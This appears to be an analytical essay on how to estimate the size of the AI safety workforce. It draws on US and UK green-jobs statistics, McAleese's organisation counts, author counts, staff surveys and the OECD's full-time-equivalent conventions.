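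In both studies, the labellers followed shared rules. Agreement can fall sharply when the rules differ. Silva compared the two studies' labels for papers that appeared in both and found that only 27.3% of the 1,882 papers Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety met the narrow definition. For ethics papers, the figure was 81.1%. The choice of definition therefore affects the labels far more than the choice of labeller. Agreement may also be lower in a workforce survey, because much of the work inside companies has no abstract stating its aims, as published papers do.

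### Exclusive and overlapping categories

Statisticians can publish figures that suit more than one definition. The ONS includes nuclear power in its green-jobs total but also publishes the nuclear figure separately, so users who don't consider it green can subtract it. An AI safety count could do the same with nested categories. If it found 400 full-time equivalents working on catastrophic risks, 300 on other reliability research and 500 on fairness and privacy, readers could use a total of 400, 700 or 1,200, depending on their definition.

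The categories have to be fairly fine for readers to apply their own definitions of safety research. ETO includes bias but leaves out most policy research, while Silva does roughly the reverse, so neither definition contains the other. Silva suggests that readers who prefer a broader definition add the reliability papers to the safety papers. This raises the share of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers that are counted from 27.3% to 58.3%, but another 32.1% are classified as general machine learning, where readers can't easily pick them out.

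Users can add and subtract categories only if each project belongs to just one. That rule can force arbitrary choices. McDowall and Fuchs note that earlier Eurostat guidance put electric vehicles under protection of air and climate, so anyone looking for them under energy saving wouldn't find them. Similarly, after a reader questioned how IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* had classified some papers, one of its authors replied that the best category may not be clear when a paper touches on several.

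McDowall and Fuchs prefer to attach several tags to each activity, as patent offices do with inventions. Tags make research easier to find, but the figures for different tags don't add up to the total. The disease categories that the US National Institutes of Health uses to report its research spending overlap in this way, so adding them would count some projects more than once.

The simplest solution is to give each project one primary category and as many tags as apply. Suppose three projects employ five full-time equivalents each. One studies interpretability, another studies misuse, and the third uses interpretability to detect misuse. Counting by tags gives ten for interpretability and ten for misuse, a total of 20, although the projects employ only 15. If the third project's primary category is interpretability, the primary figures are ten and five, which add up to the correct total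 of 15. The tags still show that ten full-time equivalents work on projects relevant to misuse.

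## Counting jobs through organisations and industries

Once statisticians have decided which work qualifies, the cheapest way to count the workers is through their employers. Stephen McAleese used this method in 2025 to estimate the AI safety workforce at 1,100 FTEs, and the US government used a more formal version to count green jobs.

### The US survey of green goods and services

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first ran its Green Goods and Services survey in 2011, to collect figures for 2010. According to BLS's *Green Goods and Services*, a green job for this purpose is one in a business whose goods or services benefit the environment or conserve natural resources. Sommers, in *BLS green jobs overview*, describes how the agency turned that definition into a number:

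1. BLS went through the definitions and product lists of all the most detailed industry codes, about 1,200 of them, and picked out the industries in which an employer might produce something green. The current list has 325.
2. It drew a sample of about 120,000 establishments (single workplaces, such as a factory or an office) in those industries, mainly from the tax records that employers file for unemployment insurance.
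3. It asked each establishment whether it sold any green goods or services and, if so, what percentage of its revenue came from them.
4. It multiplied that percentage by the establishment's total employment.
5. It used the results to estimate the number of green jobs in all establishments in the 325 industries.

The rule in the fourth step is:

green jobs = total employment × green share of revenue

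Suppose a building firm has 50 employees and earns 40% of its revenue from insulating homes. BLS would count 20 green jobs, without identifying who holds them. If the firm only insulated homes, BLS would count all 50 jobs, including those of managers and secretaries. BLS would count none of the jobs if the firm's industry were not on the list.

The rule assumes that a dollar of green sales takes about as much labour as a dollar of other sales. If insulation is slow work and it takes 30 of the 50 employees to earn that 40%, the rule misses ten jobs. BLS knew this, but its field tests showed that employers could usually report a share of revenue but not a share of staff, because many employees worked on both green and other products and office staff served the whole business. Statistics Canada, which invented the revenue method, had already met the same problem.

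Non-profits, government bodies and start-ups without revenue can't answer a question about sales. BLS asked them instead for the percentage of employees who worked primarily on green goods or services.

For 2010, BLS estimated 3.1 million green jobs, or 2.4% of US wage and salary employment. Establishments that did only green work had 59% of these jobs. The assumption about labour doesn't affect the count for those establishments, so at most 41% of the total depends on it.

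About 82% of establishments in the chosen industries reported no green activity. BLS had expected green producers to be hard to find, so it also used internet searches and a private publisher's database to list about 13,000 establishments already known to produce something green. It gave these a higher chance of selection.

A count of AI safety jobs would need such a list even more. Suppose 1,000 of a country's million workplaces do some safety work. A random sample of 10,000 workplaces would include about ten of them, and each would represent 100 workplaces. If one of the ten were a company with a safety team of 200, that team alone would add 20,000 people to the estimate. It would be better to survey every known safety employer and sample only the rest.

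### Bus drivers and refuse collectors

Critics examined which jobs made up the 3.1 million counted as green. In *BLS Green Jobs Report*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Kreutzer (2012) pointed out that school and employee bus transport had 160,896 green jobs and waste collection had 116,293, while engineering services had only 100,847. Servicing septic tanks and portable toilets accounted for over 30 times as many green jobs as solar power generation. More than half of all steel mill jobs were counted as green because the mills use so much scrap.

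Kreutzer concluded that the total was useless for measuring the effect of green jobs policies, because few of the jobs it counted could have come from subsidies or mandates. American steel mills, for example, had been moving towards scrap for decades.

BLS decided early on that a job's greenness should depend on the effect of the product, service or activity, not on the worker's occupation. Its definition explicitly includes collecting and recycling waste, so refuse collectors qualify even though their trade is old. Bus services presumably qualify because a full bus uses less fuel than many separate cars. BLS also wanted to avoid policy judgements, so it refused requests to count only jobs with good wages or union membership. Counting only "jobs of the future" would also have required a policy judgement.

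The agency counted jobs at mills that make steel with recycled content, where the environmental benefit arises, but not jobs at factories that make things from that steel. It also left out all jobs in transporting and selling green goods.

Kreutzer is right that the total can't show what the subsidies achieved, but the same is true of any count of existing jobs, however narrowly defined. Kreutzer found the examples in figures that BLS published by industry, so readers can subtract the bus drivers from the total, just as they can subtract nuclear power from the British one.

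An AI safety survey could go wrong in the same way as the steel figure. If it asked companies what share of their revenue came from "AI systems with safeguards", a chatbot company could truthfully answer 100%, and the survey would then count its whole sales department as AI safety workers.

### Industries and firms in the UK

ONS's industry-based estimate of green jobs in 2024 is 652,100 FTEs. Its firm-based estimate is 12.6 million, about 19 times as many.

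The industry approach counts jobs in green activities such as renewable energy and waste management. No single survey covers them all, so ONS combines the UK's environmental accounts, a survey of the low-carbon and renewable energy economy, and a general survey of employment by industry. The environmental accounts for 2024 were not ready in time, so ONS used sources such as the employment survey to estimate how the jobs in those accounts had changed since 2023. ONS leaves out activities for which it has no data source, including most work on decarbonising the electricity grid.

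ONS sends its low-carbon survey to about 25,000 businesses a year in industries likely to contain low-carbon activity (Jones and Wilson, 2025, *Developing ONS's environmental business surveys to measure a changing economy*). The survey includes every business in these industries with 250 or more employees and a random sample of smaller ones, so no large employer has to represent others left out of the sample.

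In its firm approach, ONS ranks broad industries by their total greenhouse gas emissions, without considering what firms produce, and counts everyone who works in the ten lowest. These industries employ 46% of the UK's FTEs and produce 4.6% of its non-household emissions. An accountant in one of them counts in full, even if neither the accountant nor the employer does anything for the environment. An industry can also rank low simply because it is small.

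ONS says this measures one aspect of how green firms are, and warns against adding the estimates together. Jones and Wilson illustrate the difference with jobs that qualify in only one way. The table's last column adds comparable jobs in AI safety.

| What makes the job count | Green example | AI safety counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's own job | Sustainability officer in an oil company | Safety researcher at a company that mainly sells advertising |
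| The employer's industry | Finance officer in the low-emission vehicle industry | Accountant at an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities |
| The employer's own conduct | Cleaner in a company declared net zero | Cleaner at an AI company with a published safety policy |

The choice would matter at least as much in AI safety. The four companies in Olson's count have about 29 times as many employees as safety staff, so counting everyone at a company with a safety policy could inflate the figure by that much.

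### How jobs enter a total twice

Statisticians who combine sources can count the same job more than once. A heat pump maker with 40 staff might appear both in a survey of low-carbon businesses and in accounts of environmental products, and adding the two would give 80 jobs. Statisticians can prevent this by taking each activity from only one source, but that fails if the two sources put the same staff under different activities. ONS says it has tried to minimise double counting but that some may remain.

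Matching employers by name would remove much of the double counting, but published totals don't name employers. Adding Olson's 373 to McAleese's 1,100 would create the same problem, since both figures include safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Double counting also arises when statisticians add supply-chain jobs. A plant that sells renewable heat needs fuel, so its customers indirectly support jobs at the fuel supplier. ONS used to estimate such indirect jobs with multipliers, which are standard ratios between an industry's activity and the extra activity it creates elsewhere. Jones and Wilson explain that this gave overestimates, partly because the low-carbon survey does not separate sales to final users from sales to other businesses.

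An invented example shows why. A heating plant with 200 workers sells heat to households. It buys wood pellets from a firm with 100 workers, which buys sawdust from a sawmill with 50. The plant and the pellet firm both count as low-carbon businesses, so the survey finds 300 direct jobs. A multiplier applied to the plant adds the 150 jobs at the pellet firm and the sawmill, and a multiplier applied to the pellet firm adds the sawmill's 50 jobs again. The total comes to 500 jobs, although the three businesses employ only 350 people.

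The new method uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry. ONS first estimates how much of each low-carbon sector's turnover comes from final users, by assuming the same proportion as in the wider industry. It then works out what suppliers must produce to support those final sales:

indirect output = A(I − A)⁻¹f

Here f is the list of final sales by industry, and A is a table of how much of each industry's product goes into one pound's worth of every other industry's output. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. (I − A)⁻¹ equals I + A + A² + A³ and so on, so it adds up the purchases from suppliers, the suppliers' own suppliers, and everyone further back. ONS produces employment figures in a similar way.

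In the example, only the heat goes to final users, so the method starts from the heating plant alone. It finds 150 indirect jobs, counting the sawmill once. Adding these to the survey's 300 direct jobs gives 450, which still counts the pellet firm's 100 workers twice. Jones and Wilson say ONS has removed the double counting from the indirect estimates but is still checking the total for possible overestimation.

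If an AI company paid an outside organisation to test its models, an AI safety count could include the testers twice, once under their own employer and once in the company's supply chain. Leaving out supply-chain jobs altogether seems better, because the people who make the chips or clean the data centre do not do safety work, and the testers would still be counted under their own employer.

### McAleese's counts of 2022 and 2025

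*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) was the first of these counts. It defines AI safety narrowly, as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and gives a best guess and a 95% range for each organisation. McAleese relied most on web pages that listed an organisation's researchers, then on asking people who worked there, then on counting the people who had written publications and posts, and least on LinkedIn's employee figures.

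The best guesses added up to 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, which McAleese rounded to 300 and 100. McAleese also added up all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds for technical researchers, which gave a range of 99 to 558. This method is right only if every guess is wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, many would cancel, and the range would be closer to 200 to 375. Errors in a count like this are partly shared, because a definition that is too strict lowers every figure, so the correct range is probably wider than the second and narrower than the first.

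The first version also counted some people twice. It had a separate entry for authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. A commenter pointed out that several of the leading authors worked at organisations already on the list. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted there in about the previous six months and replaced the entry with an estimate of 80 people who worked at none of the listed organisations. Published totals don't allow this kind of matching by name.

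McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) repeated the exercise with longer lists. The corrected figures are:

| | Organisations | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, including organisations that have closed | 70 | 629 |
| Technical, active in 2025 | 67 | 604 |
| Non-technical | 49 | 500 |

The familiar figure of 1,100 is the rounded sum of the last two rows. McAleese estimated each organisation's size from its team page, LinkedIn and its research output, and called the result "an intuitive guess based on this information". Unlike the 2022 count, this one does not give a range for each organisation.

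The figures needed correcting because Apart Research, which runs AI safety research programmes, appeared twice in the technical list, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. When a commenter asked whether this was deliberate, McAleese said it was a mistake and removed the duplicate, leaving a single entry of 30. Small inconsistencies remain, but none of this changes the total much. The published technical table has 69 rows, not 70, although they do add up to 629 FTEs, and the non-technical table lists 45 organisations with 489 FTEs.

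Six organisations, including OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, appear in both the technical and the non-technical lists. Listing them twice is legitimate if the two entries cover different staff, but adding the lists' totals of 70 and 49 would overstate the number of organisations. People can also be counted twice, because the technical list includes training programmes such as MATS, whose mentors may have jobs at other organisations on the list.

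Deciding how much of an organisation to count is harder. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies many questions about AI, had ten FTEs in the original 2022 count, four in the final version after a commenter objected that ten was too high, and 25 in the 2025 count. The centre may have hired more safety researchers, but the new figure probably also includes people who work on other questions. McAleese had to guess from outside how much of an organisation's work was on AI safety, whereas BLS asked employers what share of their activity was green.

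### The figures for AI companies

The entries for the large AI companies are the most disputed. The technical list has 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The non-technical list has another 10 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and none at Anthropic.

One commenter on the 2025 count thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another found the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind surprisingly low and asked how McAleese had chosen them. McAleese replied that the figures covered teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and came partly from the companies' research agendas and publications. McAleese accepted that they could be too low because the companies had been growing so fast.

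McAleese also acknowledged that the approach leaves out employees who work on safety only part of the time. If 200 engineers at one company each spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would add 20 FTEs, more than the whole technical entry for OpenAI.

Olson's count of March 2026 is the most direct check on these entries, though a weak one. Mentat puts Olson's figure for OpenAI at about 200, eight times McAleese's combined 25, and notes that the column doesn't disclose its method. OpenAI is unlikely to have hired that many safety staff in six months, so most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of safety staff. Replacing McAleese's 105 with Olson's 373 for the same few companies would raise the total from about 1,100 to nearly 1,400, though some of the added people might be content moderators.

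*How much technical talent is there?* (2026) uses a similar method to estimate how many people at consulting firms could do machine-learning research. The researchers screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403, which together had about 3.3 million employees. Their median estimate was 1,121 people with the necessary skills, with an 80% interval of 252 to 3,165. They also invited eight companies to do a work trial, and five earned at least a conditional recommendation for technical AI safety work.

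These consultants are possible recruits, so they don't belong in a count of people already working on AI safety. The interval is still instructive because its upper bound is more than 12 times its lower bound. The researchers warn that LinkedIn may cover some regions poorly and that they often had fewer estimates for very large companies. McAleese's count also used LinkedIn, and the largest companies are the hardest part of it too.

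### What could replace the revenue share

The US method would work for some AI safety employers. A company that sells safety tests can report what share of its revenue comes from them, and a non-profit or government institute can answer the question about staff. But the method would fail for the companies that build the most capable models.

AI companies' industry codes do not identify safety work. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for example, lists the company under code 7372, prepackaged software.

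The revenue question would be worse, because customers pay an AI company for access to a model, and the price includes whatever safety work went into it. If asked what share of its revenue comes from selling safety, the company could answer 0%, because it doesn't sell safety separately, or 100%, because every model it sells has had safety training. Under the BLS rule, its safety workforce would then be either none of its staff or all of them.

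Publication counts are no substitute for job counts. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* measured safety's share of three companies' published research, but Finke warned that its biggest fault was treating all publications as equal, since a blog post from one company may represent far more work than a paper from another. A commenter also found that it had missed safety posts that Anthropic publishes only on a separate website.

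A survey could instead measure safety's share of staff time, payroll or budget. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 full-time employees, a payroll of $400 million and a total budget of $2 billion, most of which pays for computing. Its safety work takes 70 full-time equivalents and costs $35 million in pay and $15 million in computing. Multiplying each share by the 1,000 employees gives 70 safety jobs by staff time, about 88 by payroll and 25 by budget.

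| Share used | Safety's share | Implied safety jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, if the company reports no safety sales | 0% | 0 |
| Staff time | 7% | 70 |
| Payroll | 8.75% | about 88 |
| Budget | 2.5% | 25 |

Only the share of staff time gives the right number. The payroll share is too high because safety researchers in this example earn more than the average employee. The budget share is too low because the company spends most of its money on computing for other work. But companies may keep better records of pay and budgets than of hours. Payroll can also give the right number if the company reports the average pay of its safety staff. Here, $35 million divided by $500,000 is 70. Budgets are more useful for measuring how much the company spends on safety.

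BLS found that most employers with mixed products couldn't divide their staff between them, and AI companies might report the same problem. A company with a dedicated safety team should at least be able to report that team's size, but counting everyone else who contributes is harder. BLS's question for non-profits would miss most of these people because it counts only employees who work *primarily* on the activity, which excludes an engineer who spends a tenth of the week on safety. A survey would have to ask about the team and part-time contributions separately, so that a company could give a precise answer to the first question and an estimate for the second.

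## Counting by what workers do

AI companies don't sell most of their safety work separately. Green-jobs statisticians had a similar problem counting people who make their own employer's production cleaner. Apostel and Barslund give the example of a worker who maintains the pollution controls in a cookie factory. Because the factory sells cookies, a count based on green products or industries would miss this worker.

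Statisticians have tried asking employers about their workers' duties, labelling whole occupations as green, and asking workers themselves.

### Workers who make their own employer greener

Alongside its survey of green goods and services, BLS developed the "process approach." Its *Measuring Green Jobs* defines green jobs under this approach as those in which workers' duties involve making their employer's production processes more environmentally friendly or less wasteful of natural resources. Examples include a chemical engineer who develops a manufacturing process with lower emissions and a technician who tests air samples for pollution.

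A count by what workers do doesn't depend on what their employer sells, so BLS included every industry except private households. Its survey of green goods and services covered only a list of industries, and the agency admitted it didn't know how many green jobs it missed elsewhere.

BLS ran the process survey only once, in 2011, asking employers how many of their workers spent at least half their time on green technologies or practices. The count was about 0.9 million jobs, or 0.7% of US employment, according to Apostel and Barslund. The count from the goods and services survey for the same year was 3.4 million jobs, or 2.6%. BLS ended both surveys in 2013 because of across-the-board federal spending cuts.

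Under the half-time rule, employers don't have to estimate everyone's hours. But like BLS's question for non-profits, the rule leaves out people who spend less than half their time on the work.

Apart from that rule, the process approach suits AI companies better than a question about revenue. It would also cover a bank that employs people to test the AI systems it buys, even though the bank would not be on a list of safety organisations.

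### Labelling whole occupations

Statisticians can avoid a new survey by deciding which occupations are green and looking up how many people work in them. Most researchers who do this use O\*NET, a US database that links each occupation to its tasks and skills. Since 2009 it has included three groups of green occupations:

- those that a greener economy needs more of, although the work itself stays the same
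- those whose tasks change significantly
- entirely new ones

Researchers can count everyone in these occupations, or weight each occupation by its green task index:

green task index = number of green tasks / number of all tasks

If an occupation has 20 tasks and four are green, its index is 0.2, so its 1,000 workers add 200 to the total. Occupations in the first group have no green tasks, so they add nothing.

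Researchers outside the United States also need a crosswalk, a table that matches O\*NET's occupations to their own country's codes. Suppose a British occupation with 100,000 workers matches four O\*NET occupations, one of which is green. A researcher could count all 100,000 workers as green, because at least one match is green, or count only a quarter of them. Valero and colleagues tried both rules on British data. Apostel and Barslund report that 39% of jobs were green under the first rule and 17% under the second.

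ONS lists five faults of the O\*NET method:

- The research behind it was about American workers, although some evidence suggests that it also applies to the UK.
- American and British occupation codes do not match one to one, which can lead to overestimates.
- Researchers last identified green occupations in 2019 and have no plans to update the work, so the method misses newer ones.
- It treats all jobs in an occupation as green, so that every engineer counts, for example.
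- Regional figures show where green occupations are common, but not where the same occupation is becoming greener faster.

ONS still considers the method useful while the UK has no data of its own.

The fourth fault would make this method unusable for AI safety. No occupation code separates safety researchers from their colleagues, so labelling a whole code as safety work would count everyone in it, and leaving it unlabelled would count no one.

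CSET had a similar problem when it counted the people who build AI systems. Methods based on occupations or skills did not separate these people from those who use AI tools in other jobs or whose tasks AI may change. CSET instead trained a classifier to recognise AI development jobs in individual job advertisements, then estimated the size of the workforce from employee profiles. A similar classifier could look for safety jobs, but it would have very little information to use when a profile gives only a title such as "member of technical staff".

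### Asking the workers

In June and July 2025, ONS asked roughly 4,200 working adults in Great Britain, "Would you describe any part of your main job as a 'green job'?" The sample included self-employed people, whom BLS's survey of green goods and services left out.

About 26% of respondents said yes. ONS then checked the answers against each person's occupation, industry and activities, which reduced the figure to 13%. Of the people with a validated green job, around 21% said they always worked on green activities (about 3% of all respondents), and another 20% said they often did. Well over half chose neither answer.

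For a simple random sample of this size, the margin of error on the 13% would be about one percentage point, and somewhat more for a weighted survey like this one. The check changed the result by 13 points, so deciding which answers to accept mattered much more than sampling error.

A survey of individuals can also show who does the work. Men were more likely than women to have a validated green job (16% against 11%), and people earning £50,000 or more were twice as likely as those earning £20,000 to £30,000.

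ONS introduced the check after finding contradictory answers in its 2023 surveys. Of the people who described part of their job as green, 23% said they spent no time on green activities. Meanwhile, 18% said no part of their job was green but that they spent some time on green activities. Workers can therefore mistakenly exclude themselves as well as mistakenly include themselves.

In January 2024, ONS asked 2,557 working adults revised questions that allowed their answers to be checked. Checking lowered the result by 7 percentage points, compared with 13 in 2025. Because the reduction varied, a statistician who had only unchecked answers could not safely correct them by subtracting a standard amount.

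The same check would be harder for AI safety. Two researchers with the same occupation in the same industry may do quite different work, so someone would have to look at their projects.

Surveys of the general population are also much too small to find safety workers. Suppose a country has 30 million workers, 600 of whom work on AI safety. Fewer than one in ten random samples of 4,200 workers would include even one of them. Self-report is practical only where safety workers are fairly common, such as inside an AI company.

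### Why green-jobs estimates diverge

Apostel and Barslund found estimates of green jobs ranging from 0.7% to 19.4% of US employment. The table shows five of the estimates they reviewed.

| What the estimate counts | Period | Share of US employment |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who spend at least half their time making their employer's production greener | 2011 | 0.7% |
| Jobs in proportion to the green share of revenue | 2011 | 2.6% |
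| Occupations weighted by their green tasks | 2006–2014 | 2–3% |
| Jobs producing any of about 3,800 green goods and services | 2015–16 | 7.1% |
| Everyone in any of O\*NET's three groups of green occupations | 2014 | 19.4% |

They attribute much of the spread to differences in concepts, measurement techniques and decisions about which jobs to include, and only part of it to real uncertainty. Someone who wants to know how many workers will need retraining should use a different figure from someone who wants to know how many people produce green goods.

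The choice of technique alone can change the estimated green share of employment about twelvefold. Using Portuguese data for 2017, Scholl and colleagues classed 17.9% of employment as green when a single green match was enough, and between 8.7% and 12.1% when they averaged the matches. When they weighted by green tasks, they got 2.6% or 1.5%, depending on how they averaged.

Different methods may also pick out different people. Østergaard and colleagues applied several methods to Danish employees. Of everyone with a green job, only 1.8% qualified by both employer and occupation, and only 0.01% by employer, occupation and education. They took this as a sign that green jobs are diverse and spread across the economy. Another likely reason for the small overlap is that the O\*NET crosswalk groups occupations together and so counts many workers who do nothing green.

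Agreement was better at the industry level, where Vona and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 between their task-based estimates for US industries and those from BLS's revenue method. This is moderate agreement about which industries were green, but it is little evidence of whether the two methods would count the same workers.

### Why the two kinds of count can't be added

Organisation-based and activity-based counts overlap. In a hypothetical country where some workers do safety work and some employers are safety organisations, both counts would include the people who do safety work at safety organisations.

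| | Employed by a safety organisation | Employed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work | 300 people, such as evaluators at a non-profit that tests AI models | 200 people, such as the safety team at a company that sells chatbots |
| Other work | 100 people, such as the non-profit's data privacy researchers | Everyone else |

An organisation-based count that includes all staff covers the 400 people in the left-hand column. An activity-based count covers the 500 in the top row. Adding them gives 900, which counts 300 people twice (the evaluators and others who appear in both counts) and includes 100 who do no safety work. Removing the duplicates gives 600, which is still too high because it includes those 100.

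ONS's estimates overlap in the same way, because someone with a green occupation in a green industry is counted in two of them. BLS warned that its two surveys might count some jobs twice. For example, a manufacturer of solar panels might employ someone to run the panels on its own roof. The first survey would count this worker as part of a green business, and the second as someone who makes the business's own production greener.

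The surveys also separate people who do identical work. Apostel and Barslund describe two technicians who maintain solar panels at a company that isn't green. The goods and services survey counts only the one employed by an outside solar firm, and the process survey counts only the one employed by the company itself. An occupation-based count would include both. An outside evaluator and an in-house one who test the same AI model are in the same position.

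Statisticians can safely combine sources if each source covers different employers and counts only safety work. In the example, they could ask safety organisations about the 300 and other employers about the 200, then add the answers.

McAleese's guesses about what share of each organisation to count should leave out the bottom-left cell, but McAleese accepted in a comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that some of the guesses might be too high.

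### Counting by research agenda

An activity-based count of AI safety researchers can start from research agendas, lines of work that share methods or aims. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* divides a year's work into about 70 agendas and estimates the number of FTEs on particular agendas.

The review puts more than 500 FTEs "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which means repeatedly adjusting a model to improve its behaviour. Most of this work takes place in AI company teams that train models further after their initial training. McAleese's technical list has only 90 FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined. Counting by agenda therefore includes a large group that the list mostly leaves out. But these teams also make models more useful to customers, and many of them would probably fail a strict test of purpose.

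The estimates for different agendas cannot simply be added together. According to the review's *Methodology* page, people and work can appear under several agendas, so a researcher who divides the week between interpretability and lie detection might be counted twice.

Counting the names listed under a research agenda is also unreliable. The website for *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers under "pragmatic interpretability", though neither is likely to work on it full-time.

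The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They say they mostly captured work on problems that people can already write papers about. They therefore missed unpublished company research and early work that hasn't produced anything to read.

The review also leaves out policy and misuse, so even a perfect total would not cover the whole AI safety workforce. Many people may work on AI safety outside research. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working*, which announced Hilton's figure of 400, estimated with great uncertainty that about 800 more people were in complementary roles.

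### Google Scholar tags

Researchers can list their fields as tags on their Google Scholar profiles. In 2022 McAleese found 45 people with the tag "AI governance". By 2025 there were more than 300.

Anyone can add a tag, and nobody checks whether the person ever worked on the subject or still does. "AI governance" is also broader than AI safety, so a lawyer who advises companies on data protection might reasonably use it. Counting by tag misses researchers who prefer another term and people without a profile, who probably include many civil servants and company policy staff.

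Tags are more useful for finding people whom a list of organisations has missed. In 2022, McAleese found that about eight of the 45 profiles belonged to researchers who did not work at any organisation already on the list, and added an "other" entry of ten for such people.

### Counting the authors of papers

Counting authors can produce very large totals. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics, written by 20,690 people. Of these papers, 2,874 used only safety keywords, 2,959 used only ethics keywords, and 609 used both. Even if only a quarter of the authors had written about safety, there would be more than 5,000 of them, several times McAleese's total.

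The numbers are so high because anyone with one paper counts as an author. A doctoral student who helped with a single experiment counts as much as someone who has worked on safety for years. Roytburg and Miller also scored authors by how far the keywords in their papers leaned towards safety or ethics. The scores don't measure how much time authors spent on safety, because the collection excludes their papers on anything else.

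Some studies divide the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) credited an institution with a fifth of a paper if it had two of the paper's ten authors. This prevents a paper from counting in full for several institutions, but it still counts papers, not people. A researcher who spent a whole year on a ten-author paper would add only a tenth of a paper to the count.

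Any count of authors also depends on where researchers look for papers. Silva screened papers from ten conferences, and only 2.5% came from conferences on ethics and society, so the study would miss most governance researchers who publish through think tanks or law journals. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* mainly used OpenAlex, a large database of academic papers, but added publications from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites because OpenAlex sometimes had few of them.

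Author counts can also have the same gaps as lists of organisations. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) extended its collection of safety papers with work from 35 labs and some named researchers. If a lab is missing from such a list, its authors may be missing too, so an author count that agrees with an organisation-based count would not independently confirm it.

Unpublished company work is the largest gap. An engineer whose safety work goes straight into a product may never publish anything. Companies also vary in how much they publish. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* found 59 research posts from OpenAI over about ten years, 86 from Anthropic over about five, and 233 Google DeepMind papers in an index that starts only in 2023.

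### Surveying staff inside AI companies

A staff survey could reach these engineers if the companies allowed it. The companies can already measure some of their internal activity by purpose. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports how Anthropic divides its computing power. Safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

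That figure can't be converted into a number of people. A team studying a small model may need many researchers and little computing power, while one engineer can start a very large training run. But a company that can sort its computing by purpose can probably sort its staff's projects the same way.

The survey should not ask employees whether they are safety researchers. If the label brings prestige, or makes it easier to win a grant or change jobs, some people will claim it with little justification. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 employees do safety work. If all 50 claim the label and so do a tenth of the other 950, the survey will count 145 safety workers, nearly three times the true number. Because the real group is so small, even a low rate of exaggeration among other employees greatly inflates the count.

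The British survey can't show how often this happens with green jobs. Half the people who claimed one failed the check, but some may have misunderstood the term. The label seems attractive, since ONS found that 40% of working adults without a green job were interested in having one. At an AI company, the safety label could also put people off. Engineers who think of safety as another team's job might say they don't work on it, even if they spend a day a week fixing dangerous behaviour.

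It would be better to ask how much time each person spent last month on listed activities, such as testing for dangerous abilities or looking for signs of deception. The compiler could then weight the answers by hours and check a sample against project records.

The estimate also depends on who replies. In ONS's January 2024 surveys, only a little over half of the people selected responded. If 90% of the 50 safety workers replied but only 40% of their 950 colleagues did, safety workers would make up almost 11% of the replies, although they are 5% of the staff. The company's own records of team sizes would help correct this.

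Anonymous answers to a staff survey might be more honest, but nobody could check them against project records. An outside evaluator with access to those records could check named answers and keep the names confidential. Anthropic said it planned to give independent evaluators access to its internal data and have them monitor measures like its computing figures, so they could perhaps check the survey answers too.

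Even a complete survey of employees would miss safety research done by AI agents. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven work of all kinds used about 12% of Anthropic's research computing in the same July week. If agents took over experiments that safety staff now run, the survey could show fewer hours of safety work even as the amount of research grew.

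## Converting people into full-time equivalents

A staff survey or a set of project records gives a statistician a list of people and the share of their working time that each spends on safety. The OECD turns such a list into full-time equivalents with a short formula:

FTE = full-time R&D staff + (hours that other staff spend on R&D / normal annual hours of one full-time worker)

Suppose a normal full-time year is 1,800 hours. A team has three full-time safety researchers, and its part-time contributors spend 900 hours on safety research between them. The team's total is 3 + 900/1,800, or 3.5 FTEs.

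To calculate one person's full-time equivalent, the statistician multiplies the share of full-time hours they work, the share of those hours they spend on research, and the share of the year they are employed. A full-time employee who works all year and spends 30% of that time on research counts as 0.3. Someone on a 40% contract who spends 60% of that time on research and stays for six months counts as 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.12.

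No one can count as more than one FTE in a year. A researcher who works 60 hours a week in a country with a 40-hour week would be 1.5 FTEs by the formula but still counts as one, so FTEs understate the hours worked at companies where long weeks are normal. If a statistician publishes separate figures for safety research and other safety work, each person's combined contribution to the two should not exceed one FTE.

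The OECD also recommends checking whether people who spend less than 0.1 FTE on research, about 20 working days a year, contribute significantly. Anyone left out of the FTE total should also be left out of the headcount, so that both figures describe the same people. Otherwise, many tiny contributions could greatly inflate the count of people who do research.

### A company with 255 contributors

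The table shows an invented AI company where most of the people who contribute to safety research have other jobs.

| Group | People | Share of time on safety research | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Engineers who help regularly | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| Staff who divide their time equally between safety and product work | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Engineers who help occasionally | 200 | 2% | 4 |
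| Total | 255 | | 24.5 |

The headcount is 255 and the total is 24.5 FTEs. Dropping the 200 occasional helpers reduces the headcount by 78%, to 55, but the FTEs by only 16%, to 20.5. Counting only dedicated staff, which is roughly what McAleese tried to do for the large AI companies, gives 10. Counting everyone who spends more than half their time on safety also gives 10.

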